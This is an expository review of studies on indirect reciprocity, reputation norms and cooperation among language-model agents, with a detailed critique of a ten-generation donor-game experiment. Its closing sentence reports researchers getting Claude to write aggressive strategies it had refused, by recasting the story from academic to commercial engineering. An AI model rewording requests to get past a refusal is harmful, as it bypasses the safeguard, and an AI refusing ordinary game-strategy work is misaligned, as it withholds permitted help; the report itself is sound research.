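# Indirect reciprocity and cooperation norms in populations of language model agents

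## The games, the theory of reputation, and the question

Indirect reciprocity is a form of cooperation in which one individual helps another because third parties will see the help, or hear about it, and may help the helper later. The biologist Richard Alexander coined the term, and theorists have since used the idea to explain why people cooperate with strangers they will probably never meet again. Since 2024 researchers have studied the same question in groups of agents run by language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The agents play games in which each player can gain at the others' expense, and the researchers measure how much they give, take or hold back over many rounds. Some groups have sustained cooperation by attending to each other's records, while in others cooperation has collapsed.

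### What an agent is

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. An agent in these experiments is a language model given a role, a memory and decisions to make, all through written prompts. The released model that produces the agent's words, such as GPT-4o, is the agent's underlying model. Several papers call this the "base model", but that phrase usually means a model that has not yet gone through post-training, the later stage of training that turns it into an assistant.

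In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), an agent is little more than text. A system prompt gives the rules of the game and the goal of finishing with as many units of a resource as possible. In response to a strategy prompt, the agent writes one sentence on how it will play. When it is the agent's turn to give, a donation prompt supplies its name, that sentence, the round number, its own and its partner's holdings, and a short record of what the partner and the partner's earlier partners gave. In the sample prompt, an agent named 2_4 holds 74 units and faces 1_3, which holds 56 and gave away 60% of its resources in the previous round. The model writes a line or two of reasoning and the number of units to give. The experimenters' program then moves the units and composes the next prompt.

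The model retains nothing between prompts, and its weights, the internal numbers set by training, do not change during the experiments. An agent can react to a partner's meanness three rounds ago only because the program wrote it into the prompt. Learning also happens through the prompt. Vallinder and Hughes ran their game over ten generations, replacing the poorer half of the agents each time, and where the newcomers improved on their predecessors, they did so by reading the survivors' strategy sentences. Agents with the same underlying model still differ from one another because the model picks its words partly at random.

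### Three games

Most of the experiments use one of three games, all older than language models. In the donor game, a donor can pay a cost *c* to give a recipient a larger benefit *b*, or can refuse, in which case neither gains or loses anything. If *b* = 2, *c* = 1 and each player takes one turn in each role, everyone ends up 1 ahead when all help and with 0 when nobody does. A player who refuses while all the others help ends up 2 ahead, and is called a free-rider because they benefit from others' cooperation without paying for it. Vallinder and Hughes made cooperation a matter of degree by letting the donor give any amount, which was doubled for the recipient. If two agents have 10 units each and one gives 4, they end with 6 and 18.

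The public goods game involves a whole group at once. In the version that *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies, each player either puts one unit into a common pot or keeps it. The pot grows by a factor *R*, larger than 1, and all players share the result equally, whether or not they contributed. With four players and *R* = 2, full contribution turns 4 units into 8, so each player receives 2 and gains 1. If one player holds back, the pot grows from 3 to 6 and everyone receives 1.5, so the three contributors gain 0.5 each and the free-rider gains 1.5. Contributors get back only *R* divided by the number of players for each unit they put in, here half a unit, so an individual always does better by holding back as long as *R* is smaller than the number of players.

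A common-pool resource game adds time, because the players draw on a stock that regrows, such as fish in a lake, and can destroy it by taking too much. Suppose three fishers share a lake that can hold 60 fish, and the fish left each month double by the next, up to that limit. If each fisher takes 10 a month, 30 remain, the stock returns to 60, and the fishing can go on forever. If one takes 20 while the others keep to 10, the 20 fish that remain grow back to only 40, and the same catch next month empties the lake. The greedy fisher then has 40 fish and the others have 20 each. Had all three kept to 10 a month, even the greedy fisher would have had more by the fifth month.

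The games differ in how a wronged player can respond. In the donor game, a donor can refuse to help one person without hurting anyone else. In a public goods game, a player who keeps its unit hurts every other member of the group, including those who contributed, and in the lake game, a fisher who retaliates by taking more only makes the fish stock collapse sooner. This is why the theory of reputation developed around the donor game, and why experimenters who use the other two often add talk, rewards or costly punishment, in which a player spends some of its own resources to reduce another's.

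### Direct and indirect reciprocity

A single donor game gives the donor no selfish reason to help. Repetition can supply one. In direct reciprocity a player helps someone because that same person may return the favour, which requires the two to meet again and to remember each other. Indirect reciprocity drops the second meeting. Direct reciprocity rests on individual memories, as *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* has it, and indirect reciprocity on a group's collective memory. Experimenters can separate the two by design: Vallinder and Hughes arranged the pairings so that no agent ever faced an earlier partner, which left reputation as the only channel through which a gift could come back. (Helping because one has just been helped, or "paying it forward", also goes by the name of indirect reciprocity, with the label "upstream", but it does not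 depend on the recipient's record.)

Nowak and Sigmund (1998) gave the first influential mathematical account of indirect reciprocity in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*. Every player has an image score, which starts at zero, rises by one when the player helps and falls by one when the player refuses. Each player's strategy is a threshold *k*, and the player helps anyone whose score is at least *k*. In one simulation, 100 players had an average of 2.5 interactions in a lifetime, far too few for direct reciprocity to work, and left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. When the benefit of help was ten times its cost, every player had a threshold of 0 after 166 generations. This is the strictest threshold that still helps a newcomer with no record.

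All of this assumes that donors know the scores. To find out how much they need to know, Nowak and Sigmund simplified the model to two images, good and bad, set by what a player did the last time it was a donor. Some players always refuse. The others, the discriminators, help anyone whose image is good or unknown and refuse anyone whose image is bad. Cooperation can be stable only if *q* times *b* exceeds *c*, where *q* is the chance that a donor knows the recipient's image.

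The condition follows from what a player in a population of discriminators gains and loses by refusing a recipient in good standing. The refusal saves *c* but gives the player a bad image until their next turn as donor. Since the two roles are equally likely in each round, the player can expect one turn as recipient before then. On that turn, the donor knows the player's record with probability *q* and, if so, withholds *b*, so the expected loss is *qb*. With *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, *q* must exceed one half for helping to be the better choice. A refusal saves 1 and loses an expected 1.5 if donors know three records in four, but it loses only 0.8 if they know two in five, which makes refusing better.

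The game must also last long enough, because everyone starts with a good image and a free-rider profits until the first refusals become known. Nowak and Sigmund put the minimum average number of rounds at (*bq* + *c*)/(*bq* − *c*). For *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, the minimum is three rounds when every record is known, five at *q* = 0.75 and eleven at *q* = 0.6, and it grows without limit as *q* falls towards one half. Larger groups also make cooperation harder. In simulations where about ten onlookers saw each interaction, strategies that help newcomers made up 90% of the population on average in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100.

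### The trouble with players who help everyone

When Nowak and Sigmund added mutation to these simulations, occasionally giving offspring a random new strategy, cooperation rose and fell in endless cycles. Discriminators drove out the free-riders, and then players who help everyone, whatever the recipient's score, appeared among the discriminators. When nobody refuses to help, nobody has a bad score, so the two kinds of player do equally well and the unconditional helpers can become common by chance. Free-riders can then exploit them, and defection returns. Cooperative populations survived much longer when the simulation left out unconditional helpers. Vallinder and Hughes call these helpers second-order free-riders because they contribute to everyone's welfare but leave others to refuse those who don't.

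Under image scoring, discriminators are at a disadvantage against indiscriminate helpers, because refusing a bad player lowers the refuser's own score. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) quantify this disadvantage in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*. When everyone knows every reputation, assessments ignore the donor's own earlier standing, and donors help good players and refuse bad ones, a good reputation is worth exactly one extra benefit *b* over the long run. With *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, a player who refuses a known free-rider saves 1 but loses 2. The condition that makes it worthwhile to help good players, *b* > *c*, therefore makes it equally worthwhile to help bad ones, so the refusals that cooperation depends on leave the refuser worse off.

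Mistakes also damage cooperation. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) describes how a single mistake spreads. Ana means to help Ben, who is in good standing, but fails, and her image turns bad. Carla, who helps only people with a good image, refuses Ana, so Carla's image turns bad too. Dev then refuses Carla, someone else refuses Dev, and the population stops cooperating even though nobody intended to free-ride.

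### Norms that excuse a refusal

The remedy is to judge an act partly by who receives it. A reputation norm is a rule for deciding whether an observed act makes the actor's reputation good or bad. Image scoring is a first-order norm, which means the judgment depends only on the act. Under a second-order norm, it also depends on the recipient's reputation, so Carla's refusal of Ana can count as justified. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* describes the four norms that theorists study most, which differ only in how they judge acts toward people with bad reputations.

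| Norm | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

Under simple standing, Carla keeps her good name when she refuses Ana, and the chain stops with her. She would also keep it if she helped Ana, so the norm permits punishment without requiring it. Under stern judging, Carla must refuse Ana to keep her good name. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) named this norm in *Stern-Judging* and found that it emerged from simulated natural selection. Under shunning, Carla loses her good name whether she helps or refuses, just because she met Ana, and bad reputations multiply faster than under image scoring. Under all four norms, Ana can recover her good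 name by helping someone good.

How much these differences matter depends on whether players share their opinions of each other. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) modelled a population of 100 in which players copy strategies that earn more, the recipient of help gains five times what the helper gives up, and everyone holds the same opinion of each player. On a scale where 1 is full cooperation, average cooperation was about 0.96 under stern judging, 0.75 under simple standing, 0.51 under image scoring and 0.24 under shunning. When each player instead kept a private opinion, cooperation under a norm close to stern judging fell from the highest level to almost none, while cooperation under a norm close to image scoring stayed moderate.

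The reversal happens because stern judging spreads disagreements from one person to another. Suppose two observers disagree about Ben. When Carla helps him, a stern judge who thinks well of Ben approves of her, and one who thinks badly of him does not, so they now disagree about Carla too. Image scoring ignores Ben's reputation, so disagreement cannot spread this way. Simple standing is in between, because helping always earns a good reputation and only refusals can divide the observers. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki report from earlier analysis that simple standing can remain stable when opinions are private and mistakes occur, whereas stern judging cannot. A designer of language model agents makes reputations public by printing the same record in every prompt, and private by leaving agents to rely on their own notes or gossip.

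### What the leading eight have in common

Ohtsuki and Iwasa, in *The leading eight*, widened the search to third-order norms, which also take account of the donor's own reputation before the act. An assessment rule of this kind must cover eight situations (help or refusal, good or bad recipient, good or bad donor), which gives 256 possible rules. Sixteen rules for how to act go with each of them, for 4,096 combinations in all. Eight keep cooperation both high and stable when reputations are public and players make occasional mistakes. These are the leading eight, and they share four properties:

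- A good donor who helps a good recipient stays good.
- A donor who refuses a good recipient becomes bad, whatever the donor's standing before.
- A good donor refuses a bad recipient, and stays good.
- A bad donor who helps a good recipient becomes good again.

That leaves three situations open: a good donor helps someone bad, a bad donor helps someone bad, and a bad donor refuses someone bad. A norm may go either way on each, which gives eight norms, including simple standing and stern judging. Image scoring and shunning have every property except the third, so they differ from the eight in whether observers accept that a refusal can be deserved. Glynatsi and colleagues judge human behaviour broadly consistent with the four principles but call the evidence mixed on whether people see justified punishment as justified. We therefore can't assume that a language model, which has learned from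 human writing, will judge refusals that way either.

The rule changes somewhat in groups. Wei and colleagues searched the corresponding norms for three-player public goods games and found 128 that hold up even when contributions are multiplied only slightly. Under all of them, a player contributes when both others are good, and a good player withholds when exactly one of them is bad, although that also hurts the good one. With two players, the rule reduces to the leading eight. Under 12 of the 128, a population with too many bad reputations never recovers and ends up with almost everyone bad, which does not happen in the pairwise game.

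### Inherited, emergent or instructed

The theory of indirect reciprocity doesn't assume that players are kind. They have fixed strategies, and selection favours the strategies that earn more. A language model agent, by contrast, has been trained on vast amounts of human writing about fairness, trust and reputation, quite possibly including papers on the donor game, and post-training has usually pushed it towards being helpful. When a group of these agents cooperates, the cooperation may therefore come from their training as well as from the incentives the theory describes.

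Cooperation among language model agents may be inherited, emergent or instructed. It is inherited if training gave the model a tendency to cooperate before the game began. In Vallinder and Hughes's runs with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first generation gave away between 44% and 54% of its resources on average, before any agent had read a survivor's advice. Cooperation is emergent if the agents' interaction, selection or learning during the experiment produced it, as when later generations give more than the first, or when agents give more to partners with a generous record and the group prospers as a result. It is instructed if the experimenters requested it in the prompt, either openly, with an altruistic persona, or through a milder hint. Pires and colleagues, for example, told models that their judgements could affect others' choices and that the goal was to maximise cooperation,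 and the way the models assigned reputations shifted.

Experiments can partly separate instructed, inherited and emergent cooperation. Instructed cooperation should vanish when the experimenter deletes the instruction to cooperate. Inherited cooperation shows in the first move, when an agent has no record to respond to and nothing to copy. Emergent cooperation should depend on the game's mechanisms, and weaken when the prompt carries less information about past behaviour or when selection stops. These distinctions are not clean, however, because interaction may amplify an existing tendency, so that a group that starts slightly more generous ends far more so. A generous first move may also reflect only familiarity with a textbook game. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that a particular game may be over-represented in one model's training data and under-represented in another's.

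The source of the agents' cooperation matters to the dispute over whether AI systems could be kind. Some argue that niceness is unnatural, a product of peculiar circumstances in human evolution that the making of an AI will not repeat. Cooperation is stronger evidence against this argument when agents bring the tendency to the game or develop it by playing than when a prompt tells them to cooperate.

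## The donor game played over ten generations

Companies regularly replace their AI models, and users abandon agents that serve them badly. Vallinder and Hughes designed their experiment as a simplified version of this turnover. The prompts contain no instructions on how agents should judge one another. The experiment tests whether the agents learn, over ten generations, to reward givers and refuse free-riders.

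### One run, step by step

A run begins with 12 agents that all use the same model. Each reads the rules, writes a one-sentence strategy and receives 10 units. The program sorts the agents into six pairs, each with a donor and a recipient, and the recipient gets twice what the donor gives. In the next round the program forms new pairs, and donors and recipients swap roles. The game lasts 12 rounds, but the prompts don't include that number.

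Before giving, the donor sees a short chain of past gifts. Suppose it is round 4 and Ana must decide how much to give Ben. She sees what share of his holdings Ben gave Carla in round 3, what share Carla gave Dev in round 2, and what share Dev gave someone else in round 1. Ben had also seen Carla's gift to Dev when he decided how much to give her. If Ben gave little, Ana can therefore tell whether he was mean to a generous partner or to a free-rider, which she needs to know to excuse a deserved refusal. Vallinder and Hughes chose the chain because it is the least information that would let a norm of excusing such refusals emerge. They had the impression from informal trials that the models could not use a complete history.

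An agent who receives in the last round has an advantage over one who gives in it, whatever their strategies. Each generation therefore plays the game twice, starting fresh each time, so that every agent receives in the last round once. The program then ranks the agents by their average score and keeps the best six. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and final scores and are prompted to modify this advice to create their own strategies. Then all 12 play again.

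Vallinder and Hughes ran the ten-generation game five times with each of three models from 2024: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each run contained 1,440 donation decisions and cost $10.21 with Claude, $6.90 with GPT-4o and $0.09 with Gemini.

### What the score measures

The measure of cooperation is the average number of units an agent holds after the final round. Every gift creates new units, so a population that ends up richer has given more. The gains compound, though, which makes it harder to tell how much more.

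If every donor gives the same share *d* of its holdings, a round that starts with donors holding *D* and recipients holding *R* ends with donors holding (1 − *d*)*D* and recipients holding *R* + 2*dD*. The two groups then swap roles. When everyone gives everything, the first round leaves the donors with 0 and the recipients with 30. The recipients then give away all 30, and their partners receive 60. The amount doubles in every remaining round, so after the twelfth round half the agents hold 61,440 units and the other half hold nothing. The average is 30,720, the maximum that Vallinder and Hughes report. When everyone gives half, donors and recipients hold 5 and 20 after the first round, 10 and 25 after the second, and 211 and 577 after the twelfth, an average of 394.

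| Share of holdings every donor gives | Average holdings after 12 rounds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 20% | 37 |
| 40% | 172 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 60% | 931 |
| 80% | 5,413 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

Raising the donation rate by 20 percentage points adds 27 units per agent when a population starts from giving nothing, and about 25,000 when it starts from 80%. The axes on the plots of individual runs end at 6,000 units for Claude, 600 for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o, a 150-fold difference between Claude and GPT-4o. If all the agents in a population gave equally, those scores would correspond to donation rates of roughly 81%, 55% and 21%.

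Averaging scores over several runs adds another distortion, because the richest run dominates the average. If two populations give 40% and a third gives 80%, their average score is 1,919 units. A single population would reach that score by giving about 68%, but the three populations' average donation rate is 53%. Donation rates are the safer measure, although they weight a poor agent's gift the same as a rich agent's.

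### How the three models fared

Claude's populations grew richer over the generations on average, while GPT-4o's grew slightly poorer in all five runs. Gemini's had no lasting trend, and in several runs they grew richer for a few generations and then lost wealth sharply.

Vallinder and Hughes report the change in donation rate per generation only for each model's best run, which they define as the one with the most resources at the end of the tenth generation. In those runs, the average share given rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o. Selecting the richest run biases these figures upward, because giving is likely to have grown in that run. This makes GPT-4o's decline more convincing, since giving fell even in its best run.

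It isn't clear whether the percentages are percentage points or proportional changes, and the difference is large for Claude. A population that started at 50% would reach 89% after nine increases of 4.35 points, but only about 73% after nine proportional increases of 4.35%. The final score would be nearly 12,000 units in the first case and about 3,000 in the second. Claude's plotted scores fit the proportional reading better.

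Vallinder and Hughes write that Claude "reliably generates cooperative communities", but they also describe two of its five runs as failures. First-generation agents gave on average 50%, 53% and 54% of their holdings in the three successful runs, and 44% and 47% in the two failures. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population is doomed to mutual defection if its initial cooperation falls below some threshold. In the 2025 conference version, they describe an overall trend towards more cooperation and substantial variation between runs, which fits these results better than "reliably" does.

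The threshold is a reasonable guess from five runs. If first-generation giving were unrelated to the outcome, there would still be a one in ten chance that the two populations that gave least in that generation were the two that failed. The paper's supplement plots ten more Claude runs with the same settings, but Vallinder and Hughes don't say how many succeeded or how generously each began, so these runs don't settle the matter. The first-generation average also covers all 12 rounds, so it reflects how agents reacted to one another as well as how much they gave at the start. A population that happened to react badly to a few small gifts would also have a low average.

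Small initial differences in giving would matter even without a threshold. The average final score is 238 units if everyone gives 44% and 554 if everyone gives 54%. The newcomers in the second generation therefore read advice from agents with very different final scores.

### What the strategies say

The strategies are short enough to work through by hand. For each model, Vallinder and Hughes print one strategy from a randomly chosen agent in the first generation and one from the tenth, with a few more in the supplement. For a population of 12 agents that all use the same strategy, we could calculate the donation rate in each round and see where it settles.

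The Claude agent from generation 1 starts by giving 40%. After that it gives the average of the gifts in the recipient's chain, but never less than 10% or more than 70%. Twelve copies of it would give 40% in every round, so this strategy can maintain generosity but not increase it.

By generation 10, the Claude strategy has become a long formula. The agent gives 62% in the first round. After that, it takes a weighted average of the three gifts in the chain (76% of the weight on the recipient's own gift, 19% on the next and 5% on the last) and adds 19 points, up to a cap of 89%. The added points make each donor give more than the weighted average until gifts reach the cap. Copies of this agent would give 62% in the first round, 81% in the second and 89% from the third on.

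GPT-4o's strategies have the opposite tendency. The agent from generation 1 starts at 20%, adds 10 points if the recipient gave more than 50%, and subtracts 10 if the recipient gave less, with a floor of 10%. In a population of copies of this agent, everyone would start below 50%, drop to 10% in the second round, and stay there. The agent from generation 10 starts at 6%, adds 7 points if any donor in the chain gave more than half, and subtracts 4 if any gave less than a quarter. It never gives more than 42%, so gifts from agents that follow this rule can't trigger the increase.

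| Strategy, copied by all 12 agents | Donation rate it settles at | Average holdings after 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generation 1 | 40% | 172 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generation 10 | 89% | about 9,700 |
| GPT-4o, generation 1 | 10% | about 20 |
| GPT-4o, generation 10 | 6% | about 14 |

Real populations mix 12 different strategies, and the model reinterprets its strategy each time it gives, so these figures only indicate a direction. The GPT-4o strategies reward generosity only above a level that the agents using them never reach, so a free-rider among them receives the same 6% as everyone else while giving nothing. Gemini's strategies contain no numbers, so the same calculation isn't possible. Its agents planned to give "a moderate amount" and adjust, and by generation 10 they had added a "dynamic forgiveness factor" for recipients who improved.

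Claude's strategies became more detailed, but not necessarily more insightful. Agents were shown the chain of gifts so that they could learn to excuse donors who had refused to give to ungenerous partners, but Claude's formula from generation 10 does the reverse. Suppose Ben gave Carla 30%, and Dev, earlier in the chain, had given 60%. The formula gives Ben 47% if Carla had given 10%, and 56% if she had given 60%. Ben therefore receives more after holding back from a generous partner than from a stingy one, because the formula counts Carla's generosity in his favor. A separate clause for recipients who gave less than 24% ignores what their partners did.

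The same formula makes punishment unprofitable. An agent who gives nothing still receives 25% from the next donor, the formula's minimum. That donor now has a 25% gift on its own record, preceded by the free-rider's zero, and in a population that otherwise gives 89%, the next donor would give it about 42%. Giving 25% instead of 89% saved the donor 64% of its holdings, but it loses more than that on the next gift it receives, because gifts are doubled. Theorists found the same weakness in image scoring, where refusing a free-rider damages the refuser's own reputation.

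Hughes described something similar in the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies*. He said that in preliminary experiments, Claude agents seemed to punish partners who had refused to donate to a free-rider as much as they punished free-riders. He hoped that models trained to reason at length might do better.

### Shorter records and different returns

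Vallinder and Hughes repeated the experiment with shorter chains of past gifts. When the prompt contained only the recipient's own last gift, Claude agents still gave more over the generations, though the increase was less clear, and Gemini's modest improvements disappeared. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that seeing more gifts may let agents follow a more complex norm, or may just give them a better idea of how generous the population is. The printed strategies and Hughes's remark favour the second explanation. An agent that averages three gifts can estimate what others give more reliably than one that sees a single gift, and it can use that estimate without understanding when a refusal is deserved.

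They also changed the multiplier on gifts from 2 to 1.5 and to 3. With each multiplier, cooperation increased over the generations for Claude, decreased for GPT-4o and changed little for Gemini. Under the theory of reputation, giving should increase as the benefit grows relative to the cost, so it is somewhat surprising that GPT-4o declined even when every unit given became three. The GPT-4o strategies may explain the decline. If agents reward only gifts above 50% and start by giving 20% or less, a higher multiplier has little chance to influence them.

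### Adding costly punishment

In a second version of the game, donors could also punish. The prompt told them that they could spend *x* units to take away 2*x* from the recipient, and that others might do the same to them. Each unit spent destroys three units in total, so the loss is recovered only if punishment makes agents give more later. Vallinder and Hughes added the option because people in laboratory experiments often cooperate more when they can punish.

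Gemini's agents punished in 14.29% of their encounters and ended up with far fewer resources than they did without the option to punish. GPT-4o's agents punished in 1.65%, and their results hardly changed, though their scores varied slightly more from run to run. Claude's agents punished in 0.06%, and their average final resources rose. More of Claude's runs improved over the generations than in the game without punishment, although the runs still differed widely.

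Vallinder and Hughes conclude that Claude can make use of the punishment mechanism to reach higher scores. That is hard to accept as it stands. Five runs contain 7,200 encounters, so if the percentage covers all five, Claude's agents punished about four times in total, too few to have disciplined a population. The threat alone may have made agents give more, since every prompt reminded them that others could punish them. The difference may also be luck. Two of five runs with identical settings failed, so a few more successes in the next five would not be surprising. Many more runs of a version that warned agents of punishment but never let them use it would help to separate the effect of the threat from luck.

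The result for Gemini is more secure because the harm has an obvious mechanism. Its agents often punished each other, and since wealth compounds in this game, destroying units early left them with less to give in every later round.

### What the design can and cannot establish

Five runs per model is few for outcomes this variable, and cost can't have been the obstacle, since the 15 main runs cost $86 in total and a hundred more with Claude would have cost about $1,000. The difference between Claude and GPT-4o is large enough to be credible despite the small sample, because GPT-4o's performance declined in every run and Claude's successful runs far exceeded GPT-4o's best. The ordering of Claude and Gemini is also plausible. Finer claims, such as those about the threshold or the benefit of punishment, need many more runs.

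The evidence for selection is also weaker than the word "evolution" suggests. In Claude's best run, the surviving agents had been more generous than the eliminated ones in six of the nine transitions between generations, compared with two in GPT-4o's best run. A fair coin would land heads at least six times in nine tosses about a quarter of the time, and Vallinder and Hughes call the effect weak. They also found that Claude's new agents often gave more than the survivors whose advice they had read, while GPT-4o's often gave less. Giving might therefore rise or fall because of how each model rewrites advice, regardless of which agents survive, and Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they could not rule this out. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, took up the problem in a different task by adding a condition in which the program removed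 agents at random.

Another detail of the design cannot be right as described. Vallinder and Hughes state that no agent ever faces an earlier partner, which would exclude direct reciprocity. But the game lasts 12 rounds, and an agent in a group of 12 has only 11 possible partners. Alternating roles reduce that number to six, because the same six agents always give at the same time, so an agent must meet each possible partner twice on average. Perhaps the rule was that no donor gives to the same recipient twice, which is possible with 12 agents, but then a pair could still meet again with the roles reversed.

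The prompts prevented direct reciprocity better than the pairings did. The donation prompt contains the recipient's recent record but nothing about the donor's own past meetings, so an agent cannot recognise an agent that helped it five rounds ago. The exception is a pair that meets in two consecutive rounds, because the recipient's last gift went to the current donor, which can see its own name in the chain.

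Every agent in the published runs also had the same goal, to maximise its units after the final round, and the system prompt added that the best-performing half would survive. An agent that takes this literally might be reluctant to give to a rival, since each unit given puts it three units further behind that rival. Giving half of one's holdings is notable under such a prompt, and GPT-4o may have given little partly because it was following the instruction. A model that interprets the instruction to maximise units more narrowly will look less cooperative, though it might give freely if the prompt asked it only to play.

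Vallinder told Cognitive Revolution that he had varied the prompts, though not systematically. The models cooperated when he told them to. Reminding GPT-4o that others would repay cooperation had surprisingly little effect. He also assigned the agents personalities, with scores from 1 to 7 on five traits that psychologists use. When every agent had the personality he thought most favourable to cooperation, GPT-4o gave far more. But he never saw GPT-4o's giving increase from one generation to the next, so in his trials a prompt could raise how much the agents gave without making them learn to give more.

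Each of the main runs used a single model. In the same interview, Vallinder described a mixed run that began with four agents of each model and added two newcomers of each model in every later generation. Its scores were only slightly above those of GPT-4o alone, and they fell slightly over time. He thought that GPT-4o's agents did well at first by exploiting the generous agents, who then adjusted and gave less. Results from other games also suggest that cooperation is easier in single-model populations. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models, and most of those that also played against other models cooperated with them no more than with copies of themselves. This gives some reason to treat Claude's scores as a measure of what it can do with other Claude agents.

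In their discussion, Vallinder and Hughes take their experiments to disprove the idea that language models in general can evolve human-like cooperation. A few clear failures are enough to disprove such a general claim. The experiments don't establish that one company's models are more cooperative than another's, and Vallinder and Hughes note that models may behave quite differently in other games.

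### Can cooperation last in a game that ends?

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* that Vallinder and Hughes tested cooperation in a game of finite length, where cooperation is not an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Zhu and colleagues prove that when self-interested players repeat the donor game for a known number of rounds, the only equilibrium that holds at every point in the game is for everyone to refuse to donate every time.

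The proof works backwards from the last round. A self-interested donor in round 12 keeps everything because it can't be repaid later. A self-interested donor in round 11 can foresee that nobody will reward it in round 12, so it keeps everything too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Accurate public records don't help, because a good reputation doesn't benefit its owner if no future donor will act on it. On this view, Claude's agents cooperated by mistake, and better reasoners would have refused to give from the start.

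The backward-reasoning argument depends on everyone knowing which round is last, and Vallinder and Hughes kept that from the agents for this reason. The agents' strategies confirm that they didn't know. One Claude agent in generation 10 planned to raise its gifts every three rounds until round 15, although the game had only 12 rounds. Another planned to give an extra 7% in the final 14% of rounds, which it could not identify. Giving more near the end is also the opposite of what backward reasoning implies.

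When the end of a game is uncertain, theorists usually treat the game as endless and give future rounds less weight. Zhu and colleagues show that cooperation can then be an equilibrium if everyone sees the full record and the weight on the next round is at least *c*/*b*, the cost of helping divided by the benefit. In Vallinder and Hughes's game, the recipient gets twice what the donor gives up, so the minimum would be one half. Roughly, a donor who thinks another round is at least as likely as not can have a selfish reason to give. The result doesn't carry over exactly, because donors saw three past gifts rather than the full record and the amounts at stake changed from round to round. Even so, the proof that cooperation must unravel does not apply to agents who did not know how long the game would last.

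The objection keeps some force in another form, because selection acts on all 12 rounds, whether or not the agents knew there would be 12. Suppose everyone gives half, except for one agent who gives nothing in round 12. In the game where it gives last, it finishes with 422 units instead of 211. In the game where it receives last, it finishes with 577 as before. Its average is about 500, against 394 for the others, so it survives. The prompts include the round number, so a strategy could include a rule to give nothing in round 12, and newcomers could read and copy it. Over many more generations, this might wear cooperation down from the last round backwards, even if no agent ever worked out why. None of the printed strategies has such a rule, but there was little opportunity for one to appear in ten generations with six newcomers each.

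Zhu and colleagues' second criticism is that the experimenters' program supplied every agent with true records. Agents in the real world would have to find out about each other, and some of their sources would be wrong or dishonest. Vallinder and Hughes's experiment therefore tests what agents do with reliable reputations, but not whether they could have built them.

### Newer models

No one seems to have published a rerun of the ten-generation donor game with models released in 2025 or 2026, even though Vallinder and Hughes made their code public and invited others to try new models. Their ranking of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o therefore covers only three models from 2024, and nobody has shown whether it holds for their successors.

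The nearest evidence comes from other games. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applies an earlier protocol for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate, to four newer models from three companies. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) does have strategies spread by imitation, with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, but in games where a whole group shares a resource or a cost. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, the comparison of 25 models, describes Anthropic's most advanced models as cooperative and responsive. They cooperated every time with a partner who always cooperated, and much less with one who always defected. That agrees with how Claude's agents treated generous and mean partners in the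 donor game, but the players in the 25-model comparison responded to what a partner had done to them, which is direct reciprocity.

Zhu and colleagues ran a donor game with several newer models, but without selection across generations. When only the two agents involved could see what a donor did, and agents had no other way to learn about each other, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never gave, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave 8% of the time. GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of the model that did worst in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, gave 36% of the time. Theory predicts that self-interested players without reputations will refuse to give, so these rates are weak evidence of how the newer models would behave if they could see a chain of past gifts. They are still a reason not to rank companies by one experiment.

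## Selection among strategies in larger and mixed populations

In the ten-generation donor game, newcomers rewrote the survivors' advice, which made it hard to separate the effect of selection from the effect of rewriting. Other researchers leave out the rewriting by asking a model for a set of strategies before any game begins and turning each one into a short computer program. The programs play each other, and the kinds of strategy that earn more spread through the population.

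Selection runs without any model calls, so a trend can come only from payoffs and chance. But members of the population can only switch between existing strategies, whereas a newcomer in the donor game could in principle have written down a norm that no earlier agent had followed. The method also needs a model to answer only once or twice per strategy instead of once per move, which makes populations of several hundred practical.

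### Strategies written in advance

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the two players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. A match lasts 1,000 rounds against the same partner, so the game tests direct reciprocity and reputation plays no part.

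The researchers asked each model for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, and GPT-4o translated all of them into code. They did this with each of three kinds of prompt. The plain prompt described the game. The self-critique prompt also asked the model to criticise its strategy and rewrite it. The disguised prompt replaced the game with a story, such as a trade negotiation. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for an early story in which academic researchers could hide findings from a colleague, so the team changed the setting to commercial engineering.

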